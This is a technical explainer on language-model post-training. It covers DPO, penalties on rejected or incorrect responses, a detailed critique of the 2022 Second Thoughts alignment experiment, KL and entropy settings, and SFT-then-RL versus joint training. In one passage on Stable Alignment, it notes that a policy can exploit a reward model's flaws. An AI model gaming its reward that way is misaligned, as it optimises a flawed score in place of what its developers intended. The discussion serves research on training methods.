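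When DPO was run on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses had most of the effect on prompts like those in the training data. On prompts from HH-RLHF, which the model had not trained on, early updates on the preferred responses moved the model towards the endpoints, while the penalty on the rejected responses moved it away. Later in training, these effects reversed. Removing the penalty early on, or the preferred responses later, lowered the model's win rate, so each was useful even while it moved the model away from the endpoints.

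This is some evidence that rejected responses affect how a model generalises, but it is indirect, because an endpoint is what the final model wrote, whether or not it was a good answer. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the preferred responses to the penalty. It had higher win rates than ordinary DPO on all the models they tested.

### Scoring what the policy writes now

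A trained model also writes responses that appear in neither half of the data. Suppose that after SFT on the mixture, the model answers "Tell her it was a burst pipe" 10% of the time and gives the other three answers with probabilities of 0.27, 0.36 and 0.27. A dataset filter can't remove the burst pipe answer because it isn't in the dataset, but a classifier can score it when the policy writes it. If the classifier gives it a 0.1 chance of being aligned, RL with log *f* and β = 1 reduces its probability from 10% to 2%. If the classifier mistakenly gives it 0.9, its probability rises to 17%.

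Sampling from the current policy also makes penalties safer. With a fixed dataset, the logarithmic penalty keeps lowering the probability of an unaligned response long after the model has stopped writing it. On-policy training penalises a response only when the model produces it, so it applies the penalty less often as the response becomes rarer.

Zhu and colleagues tested how far penalties alone can go. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems from MATH, sampling eight solutions to each problem and checking the answers. One run updated the model only on correct solutions and another only on incorrect ones. A third used both but gave the correct ones a tenth of the weight. The table gives the percentage of test problems for which at least one of 1 or 256 attempts was correct:

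| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, correct at one tenth | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

On MATH, the model trained only on its mistakes outperformed the one trained only on its successes and nearly matched GRPO. It also kept the variety of the original model. Rewarding correct solutions made the model repeat the ones it had already found, so it solved fewer problems in 256 attempts than before training. The AIME differences at 256 attempts are less reliable because the contest has only 30 problems, and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two of them.

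Penalties worked here because the model could already solve most of the problems. It could solve almost 97% of them within 256 attempts, so the probability taken from wrong solutions could move to correct ones. The clearest case was Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without long reasoning. With reasoning switched off, penalties alone brought it to 94.0% on MATH, close to its 94.5% with reasoning on. Training on correct solutions alone did not improve it. Zhu and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen models, which are unusually strong in mathematics. If a model rarely writes aligned responses, penalties might just replace one bad answer with another.

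With penalties alone, performance also declined noticeably after several hundred updates, but it did not decline in the run that gave correct solutions a tenth of the weight.

In Wang and colleagues' experiments with PPO and GRPO, the rewarded responses consistently moved the model towards its final answers, while the penalised ones moved it away throughout training. They take this as a sign that penalties preserve alternative answers, which fits the variety that Zhu and colleagues measured. The best penalty strength varied, with some of Wang and colleagues' improved runs weakening it periodically and one version of GRPO strengthening it as the model solved more of the problems on every attempt.

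Zhu and colleagues could label each new solution by checking its answer. But a dataset of aligned and unaligned responses has labels only for the responses already in it, so on-policy penalties for unaligned text rely on a classifier to judge text that no labeler has seen.

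## The Second Thoughts experiment: two refinement stages compared

In 2022, Ruibo Liu of Dartmouth College and five colleagues compared two refinement stages in *Second Thoughts are Best*. The paper calls them adversarial imitation learning and value modeling, but both names are misleading, since the first trains no discriminator and the second trains no critic. Although the data contained both aligned and unaligned responses, the negative examples were aligned responses paired with the wrong question, so neither stage learned to tell aligned text from unaligned text.

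The language model was GPT-2 medium, which has about 345 million parameters. Its scores are now of historical interest, but the experiment's design still shows how much a refinement stage depends on its negative examples.

### Training on corrections

Liu's team wanted a model that could recover from what they called a poisoned context, meaning one that already contains an unaligned response from a user or from the model itself. They therefore gave the model both the situation and the unaligned response as input, and trained it to write the aligned response. The pairs came from three datasets:

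| Dataset | Size | Situation | Unaligned response | Aligned response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Stories | 20,000 | A short scene | An immoral action | A moral action |
| MIC | 38,000 | A question to a chatbot | An answer that badly violates a moral rule of thumb | An acceptable answer |
| ETHICS-Deontology | 25,356 | An everyday request | An unreasonable excuse | A reasonable excuse |

Between the two responses, the team inserted the word-by-word edits that turn one into the other. A program found these edits by dynamic programming, which solves a problem by first solving smaller versions of it. Suppose the unaligned response is "Go ahead" and the aligned one is "Ask, then go". If each insertion, deletion and replacement costs 1, the cheapest ways to get from each beginning of the first to each beginning of the second cost:

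| | (nothing) | ask | ask then | ask then go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| go | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| go ahead | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The program fills in the table from the top left. For each cell it takes the smallest of three totals: the cell above plus a deletion, the cell to the left plus an insertion, or the cell diagonally up and to the left plus a replacement. The diagonal step adds nothing when the two words are the same, which is why the "go" row ends in 2. The bottom right cell gives the total edit distance, 3, and tracing the choices backwards gives the edits.

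Several chains of edits have a total weight of 3 here. One inserts "ask" and "then", keeps "go" and deletes "ahead". Another replaces "go" with "ask" and "ahead" with "then", and inserts a new "go" at the end. If deletions have a weight of 2, the first chain's total rises to 4 and the second's stays at 3. If replacements have a weight of 2 instead, the first stays at 3 and the second rises to 5.

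Liu's team used this to get several chains from each pair. They ran the program with five sets of costs for insertion, deletion and replacement: (1,1,1), (1,1,2), (1,2,1), (2,1,1) and (1,2,3). These are less varied than they look. Every word of the unaligned response is kept, replaced or deleted, and every word of the aligned one is kept, replaced or inserted. With costs *a*, *b* and *c*, and with *K* words kept and *R* replaced, the total for a given pair is therefore

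$$\text{constant} - (a+b)\,K - (a+b-c)\,R$$

Under (1,1,2) and (1,2,3), *R* drops out and the optimal chain is one that keeps the most words. Under (1,2,1) and (2,1,1), kept and replaced words are weighted 3 to 2. The five settings therefore give only three different problems, and any further variety must come from how the program breaks ties.

The edits follow the wording rather than the moral reasoning. In one Moral Stories example, Sally takes a bracelet from her mother's drawer without asking. In the aligned version, she asks about the bracelet and requests it for her birthday. The published chain of edits inserts "asks" after "Sally" and replaces "takes" with "about".

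A second program put each chain into plain English. The team then fine-tuned GPT-2 to generate the chain and the aligned response from the situation and the unaligned response. This step is still SFT, and both refinement stages started from the resulting edits-only model.

### What the negative examples were

The edits-only model often wrote harmless corrections that had little to do with the situation. In one story, Jerry calls his friends pigs because they eat lunch together. The model changed this to Jerry telling his friends that his favourite ice cream is chocolate. Liu's team added the refinement stage mainly to make such corrections coherent with the situation.

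They built the negative examples for that purpose by taking, for each situation, the aligned response to a different situation and computing the edits that led to it. In MIC, for instance, "A heavy rug or blanket" is the aligned answer to a question about what to use to put out a fire. It would be a negative example for the question about the neighbour's flat, because it is morally fine but off topic.

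The unaligned responses appear only in the input of both positive and negative examples. A scorer trained on these examples can learn whether a correction fits the situation, but no example marks an unaligned response as a bad correction. The scorer therefore isn't specifically trained to give a low score to "Go ahead, she won't mind", which is on topic.

### The adversarial stage

For the first stage, Liu's team trained a separate language model on the negative examples alone. Write π_neg for this model, π₀ for the edits-only model and π_θ for the policy during refinement. At each token, the stage maximises

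$$J_{\text{AIL}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[-\log \pi_{\text{neg}}(a \mid s) + \alpha \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where *s* is the text so far and *a* the next token. The first term rewards tokens that the negative model finds improbable. Suppose that model starts its correction with "A" with probability 0.3 and with "Ask" with probability 0.05. The rewards are then 1.2 for "A" and 3.0 for "Ask", so training moves the policy towards "Ask". But few of the negative model's training responses would start by giving permission. If it gives "Go" a probability of 0.01, "Go" earns 4.6, the highest reward of the three.

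Unlike the discriminator in GAIL, the negative model is trained on neither the policy's output nor the correct responses, and it stays fixed. The stage penalises resemblance to one kind of bad text without measuring resemblance to good text. The negative model is more like the anti-expert in DExperts, except that training builds its effect into the policy's weights.

The second term has the same form as the SFT objective, but its tokens are sampled from the policy itself. The average of log π_θ over those tokens is the policy's negative entropy, so this term favors a policy that concentrates probability on fewer tokens. The KL penalty discourages the policy from dropping tokens that the edits-only model used.

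### The value modeling stage

The other stage uses a classifier, *f*, trained on the positive and negative examples together. It takes as input the situation, the unaligned response, the edits and the finished correction, and estimates the probability that the correction matches the rest of the input. It scores only finished responses, so it is a reward model rather than a critic.

Each dataset had its own classifier, based on the language model RoBERTa-large. The classifiers reached F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, of 99.7 on Moral Stories, 91.0 on MIC and 91.9 on ETHICS. The Moral Stories score may be near perfect because the classifier could rely on matching names. The scenes usually name their main character, so an action borrowed from another scene often names the wrong person.

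The published reward is the logistic function of log *f*, which simplifies:

$$r = \sigma(\log f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\log f}} = \frac{1}{1 + 1/f} = \frac{f}{1+f}$$

Since *f* is a probability, the reward runs from 0 to 0.5. It is 0.09 for *f* = 0.1, 0.33 for *f* = 0.5 and 0.47 for *f* = 0.9. Raising *f* from 0 to 0.5 adds twice as much reward as raising it from 0.5 to 1, so the stage does more to remove clearly unrelated corrections than to improve fairly good ones. If the code applied the logistic function to the classifier's logit instead, the result would be *f* itself, which may have been the intention.

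At each token, the stage maximises

$$J_{\text{VM}} = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_0}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_0(a \mid s)}\, r_t\right] + \lambda\, H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

The samples come from the edits-only model, and the ratio corrects for the difference between it and the current policy. For example, a token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.4 counts double. The token reward *r_t* is the token's share of the whole response's reward, assigned with a discount factor of 0.95. *H* is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, so the last term rewards variety, which is the opposite of what the α term does in the adversarial stage.

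Neither formula describes a good model at its optimum. The team set β to 0.02, which makes the KL penalty very weak. If one token's reward from the negative model is at least 1 higher than every other token's, the other tokens together can keep at most 2% of the probability. The policy would then favor whichever of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens the negative model rates least likely, which would usually produce nonsense. The value modeling formula has no KL penalty, and with the team's λ of 0.6, its optimum would produce text that is close to random. For a single choice of token, the optimal probabilities are proportional to exp(*r*/λ), so the best token could be at most exp(0.5/0.6) = 2.3 times as probable as the worst. If the code matched the formulas, the good results depended on stopping long before either optimum, so the number of updates is as important as any published setting.

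### What the raters found

Liu's team recruited 297 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 99 for each dataset. The raters did not know which method had written a correction. They judged how much it improved on the original response's alignment with human values, and how coherent it was with the situation, both on a scale from 1 to 7. Each cell below gives the average for alignment, then coherence:

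| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on all responses | 2.48 / 2.96 | 2.88 / 3.89 | 2.11 / 4.02 |
| SFT on aligned responses only | 2.70 / 2.54 | 2.51 / 3.35 | 3.90 / 4.93 |
| DExperts | 4.47 / 4.40 | 4.68 / 4.78 | 4.30 / 3.91 |
| Edits only | 3.80 / 4.37 | 4.87 / 5.47 | 3.86 / 4.98 |
| Edits, then adversarial stage | 4.55 / 5.13 | 5.40 / 5.99 | 5.04 / 5.47 |
| Edits, then value modeling | 4.85 / 5.26 | 5.48 / 5.88 | 5.57 / 6.03 |

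Both stages improved on the edits-only model in every column. On alignment, value modeling added 1.05 points on Moral Stories, 0.61 on MIC and 1.71 on ETHICS, while the adversarial stage added 0.75, 0.53 and 1.18. The edits-only model scored below DExperts on alignment on two of the three datasets.

The much larger gap between the refined models and the two SFT baselines is weaker evidence about the effect of refinement. SFT on aligned responses alone included no unaligned responses to correct, but the test required correcting one. The edits-only model had already learned that task, so it is the right baseline for judging what a second stage adds.

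The reward for coherence also raised alignment, in several cases by more than it raised coherence. The wording of the question probably explains much of this. Raters judged how far the correction improved on the original, and replacing an insult with a remark about ice cream is harmless but does little to correct it. Once more corrections addressed the situation, more of them could count as improvements. The result therefore shows that poor coherence was limiting the alignment ratings, but it does not show whether the scorer could detect an aligned response.

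### Fluency and the published settings

Corrections from the adversarial stage were rated more fluent, averaging 5.64, 6.04 and 6.22 on the three datasets, compared with 5.41, 5.62 and 5.57 for value modeling. They also had lower perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Lower perplexity usually means smoother writing.

| Method | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
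| Edits only | 10.55 | 7.01 | 5.75 |
| Edits, then adversarial stage | 9.23 | 7.31 | 5.38 |
| Edits, then value modeling | 11.96 | 8.84 | 6.29 |

Value modeling raised perplexity on all three datasets, while the adversarial stage lowered it on two. One would expect this difference from the formulas, which reward the policy for variety in value modeling and for certainty in the adversarial stage.

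The team tuned the settings on Moral Stories using perplexity and ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording a correction shares with the reference answer:

| Setting | Value chosen | What changing it did |
|---|---|---|
| α, weight of the certainty term | 0.2 | Higher values improved perplexity but lowered ROUGE-L |
| β, weight of the KL penalty | 0.02 | Chosen because training was usually stable |
| λ, weight of the entropy bonus | 0.6 | A similar trade-off between the two measures |
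| Amount of added edit data, adversarial stage | 2 times the original data | More did not always help |
| Amount of added edit data, value modeling | 3 times the original data | More did not always help |

The limit on useful edit data is consistent with how the edit costs work, since extra copies soon repeat chains the model has already seen. The paper describes its comparison of data amounts as performance on the test set, and choosing settings on the test set slightly favours the tuned method over the baselines.

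ROUGE-L is a rough stand-in for alignment. Its correlation with the raters' alignment scores was 0.73 on Moral Stories, 0.69 on MIC and only 0.55 on ETHICS.

### Larger models and other values

Liu's team repeated the two stages on larger models, up to Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters, and measured the results with ROUGE-L. They concluded that value modeling stayed slightly ahead and that the difference became marginal as models grew. The figures are more mixed. The table gives value modeling's lead over the adversarial stage, with a minus sign where it was behind:

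| Model | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 1.53 | −1.50 | 2.64 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.64 | −1.85 | 2.40 |
| PaLM 8B | 2.36 | −0.47 | 0.61 |
| PaLM 62B | 2.38 | 0.87 | 0.19 |

The lead nearly vanished on ETHICS but grew on Moral Stories. These runs also lack an edits-only version of each larger model, so they don't show whether a refinement stage still improved results at those sizes.

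An appendix gives further results for three dialogue datasets, and value modeling has the highest ROUGE-L on all three. However, 8 of the 18 figures for the three Second Thoughts models are identical to figures given elsewhere for Moral Stories or MIC, including all six perplexities on two of the datasets. This looks like a copying error, so it would be unwise to rely on the table.

The transfer experiment tested whether training on one set of values helps with another. The team trained models on each main dataset and, during training, tested them on two smaller ones: 299 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions, and 178 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. After about a quarter of a pass through Moral Stories or MIC, models with either refinement stage outperformed OpenAI's 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT on TruthfulQA. The pattern was similar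 on the other test, although training on ETHICS helped little there.

Removing the edit chains made transfer substantially worse, especially during the first pass through the data. The paper calls this a few-shot setting, but even a quarter of a pass covers 5,000 examples from Moral Stories or 9,500 from MIC.

### Correcting the edits by hand

Because the model writes its edits before its answer, a person can change the edits and let the model finish. In one example, Kevin smuggles snacks into a cinema. The model's correction had Kevin ask his friend to bring him a snack, which raters scored 2.19 for alignment. An annotator rewrote the edit so that Kevin asks his friend to eat a snack later, the model added "after the movie", and the rating rose to 4.27.

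Corrections made this way averaged between 5.16 and 5.28 for alignment across such failures on the three datasets. InstructGPT, which the annotators corrected by prompting it again, averaged between 3.47 and 4.62. But in Kevin's case the person wrote nearly all of the improvement, so the comparison shows that the edits are convenient to work with but is weak evidence about the model's own judgement.

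### How much the comparison can support

Individual ratings varied widely, with standard deviations mostly between 1.2 and 1.8 points. If the ratings followed bell curves with the published averages and spreads, a randomly chosen correction would outscore one from another method this often:

| Comparison | Moral Stories | MIC | ETHICS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value modeling against edits only | 67% | 62% | 82% |
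| Value modeling against the adversarial stage | 55% | 52% | 61% |

Adding a refinement stage fairly clearly helps. The two stages are nearly tied on MIC and differ more clearly on ETHICS. The team's significance tests found a difference between each refined model and InstructGPT, but they did not compare the refined models with each other. The published spread measures variation between ratings, so it doesn't show how much the averages would change if the training were repeated.

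Alignment ratings also varied with the raters' characteristics. In a regression on these characteristics, each step towards Republican on a seven-point party scale was associated with a rating 0.16 points lower for value modeling and 0.12 points lower for the adversarial stage. Across the whole scale, the differences are 0.96 and 0.72 points, and the first is almost as large as value modeling's whole gain on Moral Stories. Raters who considered alignment with human values more important also gave higher scores.

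These differences mostly affect the absolute scores. The team assigned corrections to raters at random, so a sceptical group would tend to give every method lower scores. The two party effects differ by only 0.04, with a standard error of 0.05 on each, so there is no good evidence that raters' politics changed which stage looked better. But the alignment score of 5.57 depends partly on who the raters were, and 48.5% of them were Democrats and 27.9% Republicans.

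#### Missing baselines

The most useful missing baseline is best-of-*N*, in which the edits-only model would write several corrections and the classifier would pick the one that fits best, without RL. A classifier with an F1 score above 90 should often find an on-topic correction if there is one. Without this comparison, the experiment shows that a coherence score helps, but not that the policy needs to train on it.

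The experiment also lacks a version that uses the unaligned responses themselves as negatives, although the data already paired them with aligned responses to the same situation. Training the classifier on those pairs, with everything else unchanged, would have tested whether a scorer can steer the model towards human values, which is the aim given in the paper's title. A second classifier could have kept the coherence negatives, since a scorer trained only on values might give a high score to a harmless but irrelevant response. Human ratings of a model trained on plain pairs, without edit chains but with the same refinement, would have shown how much the edits contributed to the main result.

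The comparison with commercial models was also lopsided. GPT-3 and InstructGPT received only a short instruction to make the sentence align with morality, because the team wanted to imitate users who put little effort into prompts. The Second Thoughts models had trained on tens of thousands of examples of the same task. Their higher ratings show the benefit of that training but don't support the paper's broader conclusion that small models trained on decomposed examples often align better than large ones.

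### What came after

Ruibo Liu soon moved away from learned scorers. In *Training Socially Aligned Language Models on Simulated Social Interactions*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2023) argued that a policy can exploit a reward model's flaws, and that keeping the reward model in memory increases the computing resources needed for training. Their method, Stable Alignment, collects ratings in advance and trains the policy directly on them.

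The ratings come from a simulated society of 100 language-model agents on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent answers a contentious question, its neighbours rate and criticise the answer, and the agent revises it. Three such societies, run on different OpenAI models, discussed 9,662 questions from the HH-RLHF data and produced 169,000 training examples for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

Training compares several responses to the same question. With *L* for a response's SFT loss and *r* for its rating, the combined loss is

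$$L_{\text{best}} + \kappa \sum_{i \neq \text{best}} \max\big(L_{\text{best}} - L_i + M\,(r_{\text{best}} - r_i),\; 0\big)$$

where κ sets the weight of the comparison and *M* how far apart the losses should be. Suppose two responses have ratings of 7 and 3 and *M* is 0.5, so the worse response's loss should be at least 2 higher. If the losses are 1.5 and 2.5, the comparison adds 1. Once the worse response's loss reaches 3.5, it adds nothing and the model stops unlearning that response. This avoids the runaway penalty that comes from simply reversing the SFT loss.

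The negative examples are now worse answers to the same question, which fixes the main gap in the 2022 design. A later step called Realignment still gives the model an unaligned response to correct, but uses written criticism instead of the edit chain. Liu and colleagues report better results than existing methods on six benchmarks, including Moral Stories, MIC and ETHICS. On those three, they measured how often the model picked the aligned response, so the scores can't be compared with the 2022 ratings.

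More recent work supports the use of intermediate steps. In *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1 to 4 billion parameters to correct bad replies, partly on 23,600 examples from MIC. Their models first explain what is wrong with a reply, instead of using word edits as the intermediate steps. They identify the offending words if the reply is openly offensive, and work through the actions it implies, the consequences and the moral principles at stake if it is subtler. A DeepSeek model wrote these explanations for the training data.

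One test used 420 replies related to JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests that had got past a model's safeguards. The table gives the share of corrections that a GPT model judged free of harmful content:

| Model | Asked to correct, no training | SFT on pairs | SFT with both kinds of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57.4% | 60.5% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50.5% | 88.3% | 90.5% |
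| Qwen3-4B | 60.2% | 88.9% | 94.4% |

The explanations made a very large difference to the smallest model and a modest one to the other two. They also contain knowledge from a much stronger model, whereas the edit chains in Second Thoughts add no information beyond the original pairs.

Training on pairs alone could also do harm. On questions designed to elicit social bias, Qwen3-4B produced an unbiased correction 88% to 94% of the time when simply asked to revise the reply, but only 64% to 79% of the time after SFT on pairs. Small models have evidently become much better at correcting themselves on request since 2022, and narrow fine-tuning can now damage that ability.

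Chen and colleagues used no refinement stage, and Stable Alignment has no learned scorer, so neither project retests the two stages. No published study appears to have replicated the original comparison.

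## Setting up the stage: starting model, KL penalty and order

As in the Second Thoughts experiment, every refinement stage involves choosing a starting model, the weights of any penalties, and whether to keep refinement separate from SFT. Most recent evidence on these choices comes from mathematics with verifiable rewards, so it only partly applies to learned scorers.

### How much SFT to do first

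RL can only reward responses the model samples, so SFT has to make acceptable responses common enough to appear in those samples. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of GRPO groups of eight responses contain a success, and the rest provide no learning signal. At a success rate of 20%, 83% of groups contain both a success and a failure.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which the company Reflection published with its first open-weight model, borrows a formula from population genetics for how fast RL spreads a behaviour. Suppose the behaviour appears in a share *q* of responses, and its rewards are *g* standard deviations above those of the alternatives. Its average advantage is then *g*(1 − *q*), and that of the alternatives is −*gq*. Each affects the policy in proportion to how often it appears, so the log-odds *L* of the behaviour change at the rate

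$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx c\,\big[q \cdot g(1-q) + (1-q)\cdot g q\big] = 2\,c\,g\,q(1-q)$$

where *c* is a constant for the training recipe. The rate is about 25 times higher at *q* = 50% than at 1%, and a behaviour that never appears never spreads. A related formula, based on how much rewards vary within a group, predicted the reward gains of 318 training runs with a correlation of 0.79.

When a model has had too little SFT, problems appear early in RL. In *ACLArena* (2026), RL on search tasks without prior SFT made validly formatted responses less common and cut-off responses more common. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) started RL from four SFT checkpoints and found a sharp improvement once the SFT loss had fallen to about 0.16, after 2,000 steps. Continuing SFT to 4,000 steps did no harm.

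More SFT did do harm in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, for which Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. Models trained with eight passes over the same examples scored better after SFT than those trained with two, but visibly worse after RL. Choosing the shortest examples had a similar effect. Among the Llama 3 8B models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

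The loss on held-out demonstrations and the share of problems a model solves in at least one of many attempts were two better predictors of the outcome. A rising held-out loss is a warning sign when RL comes next, even though Ouyang and colleagues had found that people preferred SFT models trained past overfitting.

In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on a card game where four cards have to make 24. Face cards counted as 10 during training. When they counted as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, the model's accuracy peaked at 17.5% early in SFT and fell to 9.0% by the end. RL raised it back to 15.4%, but could not reverse the loss after much longer SFT. The researchers chose the early checkpoint by its score on the changed rules, which somewhat exaggerates the fall.

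The number of passes may matter less than the variety in the data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made 20 passes over 2,048 examples, and RL still worked very well when those examples contained two ways of solving each problem. All three of their SFT models solved about 80% of the easier problems before RL, so that score did not predict how much better the model with both methods would do after RL.

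In *SignalReasoner* (2026), a study of 3-billion-parameter models on wireless-signal problems, starting RL from the final SFT checkpoint also gave worse results, which the paper attributes to reduced variety. A better SFT loss can have the same drawback. In *PriFT* (2026), the corrected loss from *On the Generalization of SFT* produced a stronger SFT model than the ordinary loss did, but that model improved less with RL, especially when the test allowed 16 attempts.

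### When to skip it

Kang and colleagues found that SFT substantially raised Qwen3's score before RL but lowered its final score after RL. The base model could evidently already produce enough correct solutions for RL to work with. Llama 3.1 8B, which saw much less mathematics in pretraining, needs the SFT. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports that after SFT the model earned about 60% of the available reward at the start of RL, while methods without a separate SFT stage started near zero.

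Another reason to skip SFT is that the demonstrations contain only answers, so SFT would train the model to answer immediately when it needs to reason first. Bou and colleagues avoided this by starting adversarial training from a model that could already reason. Reflection instead had a model write the missing reasoning for some of its demonstrations, then checked that the reasoning fitted the action. For moral advice, reasoning added afterwards would be a model's guess at why the labelers approved of an answer.

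### The KL penalty

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes two functions of the KL penalty. The penalty keeps the policy near text that the reward model can rate, and it steadies training by penalizing every large change to the policy. An answer checker works on any text, so only the second function matters much when rewards are verifiable.

Published KL penalty weights vary widely. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used β = 0.05, while NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used 0.0001. If the program subtracts the penalty from the score of a whole response, an eightfold rise in the response's probability incurs a penalty of 0.1 at the higher setting and 0.0002 at the lower. Longer responses can accumulate larger penalties. In a response of 8,000 tokens, an average rise of 13% in each token's probability is enough to incur a penalty of 0.1 even at β = 0.0001. Other programs average the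 penalty over tokens, so copying β from another recipe is risky.

Removing the KL penalty often changes little. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), Qwen3-1.7B averaged 53.4% on five mathematics benchmarks after GRPO with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) omits the penalty because its effect on reasoning tasks is often negligible or harmful.

NVIDIA's team disagreed, at least for long runs that start from a fine-tuned model. They argued that dropping the KL penalty suits base models, which must change a lot to reason at length, but that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already do so. They found that a small penalty kept training stable and preserved variety in the model's outputs.

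However, as the policy moves away from the reference model, the penalty can grow until it outweighs the reward. So whenever validation scores stalled or fell, the team replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimiser. After the first reset, scores started improving again with the other settings unchanged.

With resets, the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but no longer how far it ends up from the SFT model. Suppose the log probability of some response rises by 2 in each of five periods between resets. The log ratio used in the penalty never exceeds 2, but the response ends up about 22,000 times as probable as it was at the start. This drift is harmless if a program can check the response. With a reward model, resetting removes the protection of staying near text similar to the reward model's training data, unless developers retrain the reward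 model as well.

Some KL figures in model reports measure how stale the responses were, not how far the model had moved since SFT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a median of 0.00022 per token for its agentic training. This is the KL between the copy of the policy that wrote the responses and the copy in training, which was on average five updates ahead.

### The entropy bonus

RL tends to concentrate probability on fewer tokens. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces this mainly to tokens with positive advantages, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that training only on correct solutions reduces variety. The models that lost the most entropy also had the least reliable confidence.

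An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability out. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens,

$$H(\pi) = \log V - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \text{uniform})$$

so the bonus pulls the policy towards choosing tokens completely at random, whereas the KL penalty pulls it towards the reference model. If a model splits its probability evenly between two sensible tokens, its entropy is 0.69. If it then moves 5% of the probability to 150,000 other tokens, its entropy rises to 1.45. The cheapest way to earn the bonus is therefore to write occasional nonsense.

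This helps explain why the entropy bonus gives little gain in language-model training, as *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports. The paper's alternative calculates entropy over a smaller set of tokens and adjusts the bonus's weight during training.

NVIDIA's recipe also preserved variety in other ways. It sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common, though a high temperature alone only delayed the loss of entropy. It skipped prompts on which all attempts succeeded or all failed. It also raised PPO's upper limit on probability ratios from the usual 1.2 to 1.4, which let the probability of unlikely tokens increase more.

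A single entropy figure can hide opposite trends in a model's reasoning and its final answers. During Beam's agentic training, the average negative log probability of sampled tokens, a rough measure of entropy, rose from 0.37 to 0.50 overall. It rose from 0.63 to 0.69 in the reasoning but fell from 0.25 to 0.06 in the final answers. Developers who care about variety in what users read should measure the answers separately.

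### Separate stages or joint training

*Joint Demonstration and Preference Learning Improves Policy Alignment with Human Feedback* (Li, Zeng et al., 2024) argues that InstructGPT's three-step sequence wastes data because the reward model never learns from the demonstrations. It also argues that the reward model and the policy are mismatched because developers train one without regard to the other.

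Their simplest example has two equally good responses. A hundred demonstrations are split evenly between them, while ten noisy comparisons favour the first by six to four. SFT gives the first response a probability of 0.5. The reward model learns a reward gap of log 1.5, and RL with β = 1 then raises the probability to 0.6, although the ten comparisons are much weaker evidence than the demonstrations. Fitting both datasets together gives a probability of (50 + 6)/(100 + 10) = 0.51.

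A stronger KL penalty would also fix this case, since β = 11 gives 0.51. It can't fix the reverse case, in which ten demonstrations split six to four and a hundred comparisons split evenly. The reward model then scores both responses equally, so RL leaves the accidental 0.6 from the demonstrations unchanged at any β. Joint training again gives 0.51, so the reverse case is the better argument for it.

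AIHF alternates between training the policy on the current reward and updating the reward model. The reward update combines the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs with a term that raises the score of demonstrations and lowers the score of the policy's own responses, so the reward model also acts as a discriminator.

In the 2024 experiments, the team trained Pythia models of 160 million and 1 billion parameters on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF. AIHF scored higher than the standard sequence and, with the larger model, stayed closer to its starting point. But the team used the same reward model to select the demonstrations and score the results, which favours the method that makes more use of the demonstrations. In a test with simulated robots, AIHF performed clearly better, but the preference data contained only poor and middling behaviour, so the separate reward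 model had no expert behaviour to learn from.

Later work on joint training mostly focused on reasoning, using worked solutions as demonstrations and an answer check as the reward. *SRFT* (2025) added the SFT and RL losses together and reported that this trained more efficiently than separate stages. *Beyond Two-Stage Training* (2025) found that a simple weighted sum of the two objectives can lower the reward.

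Then Limozin and colleagues found that many of these comparisons had used a faulty SFT baseline. To save memory, training programs often split a batch into parts and add up the gradients. A bug in one common configuration of the DeepSpeed library meant that only the first part's gradients reached the optimiser. A second, smaller bug weighted responses of different lengths incorrectly. Fixing both raised the average SFT score from 48.3 to 54.0. The SFT baseline in *SRFT* had a different problem, a learning rate ten times lower than in the other studies.

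| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, other subjects | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected SFT | 52.2 | 52.4 | 33.9 |
| Corrected SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 59.9 | 43.7 |
| Best published joint method | 53.2 | 62.5 | 21.5 |

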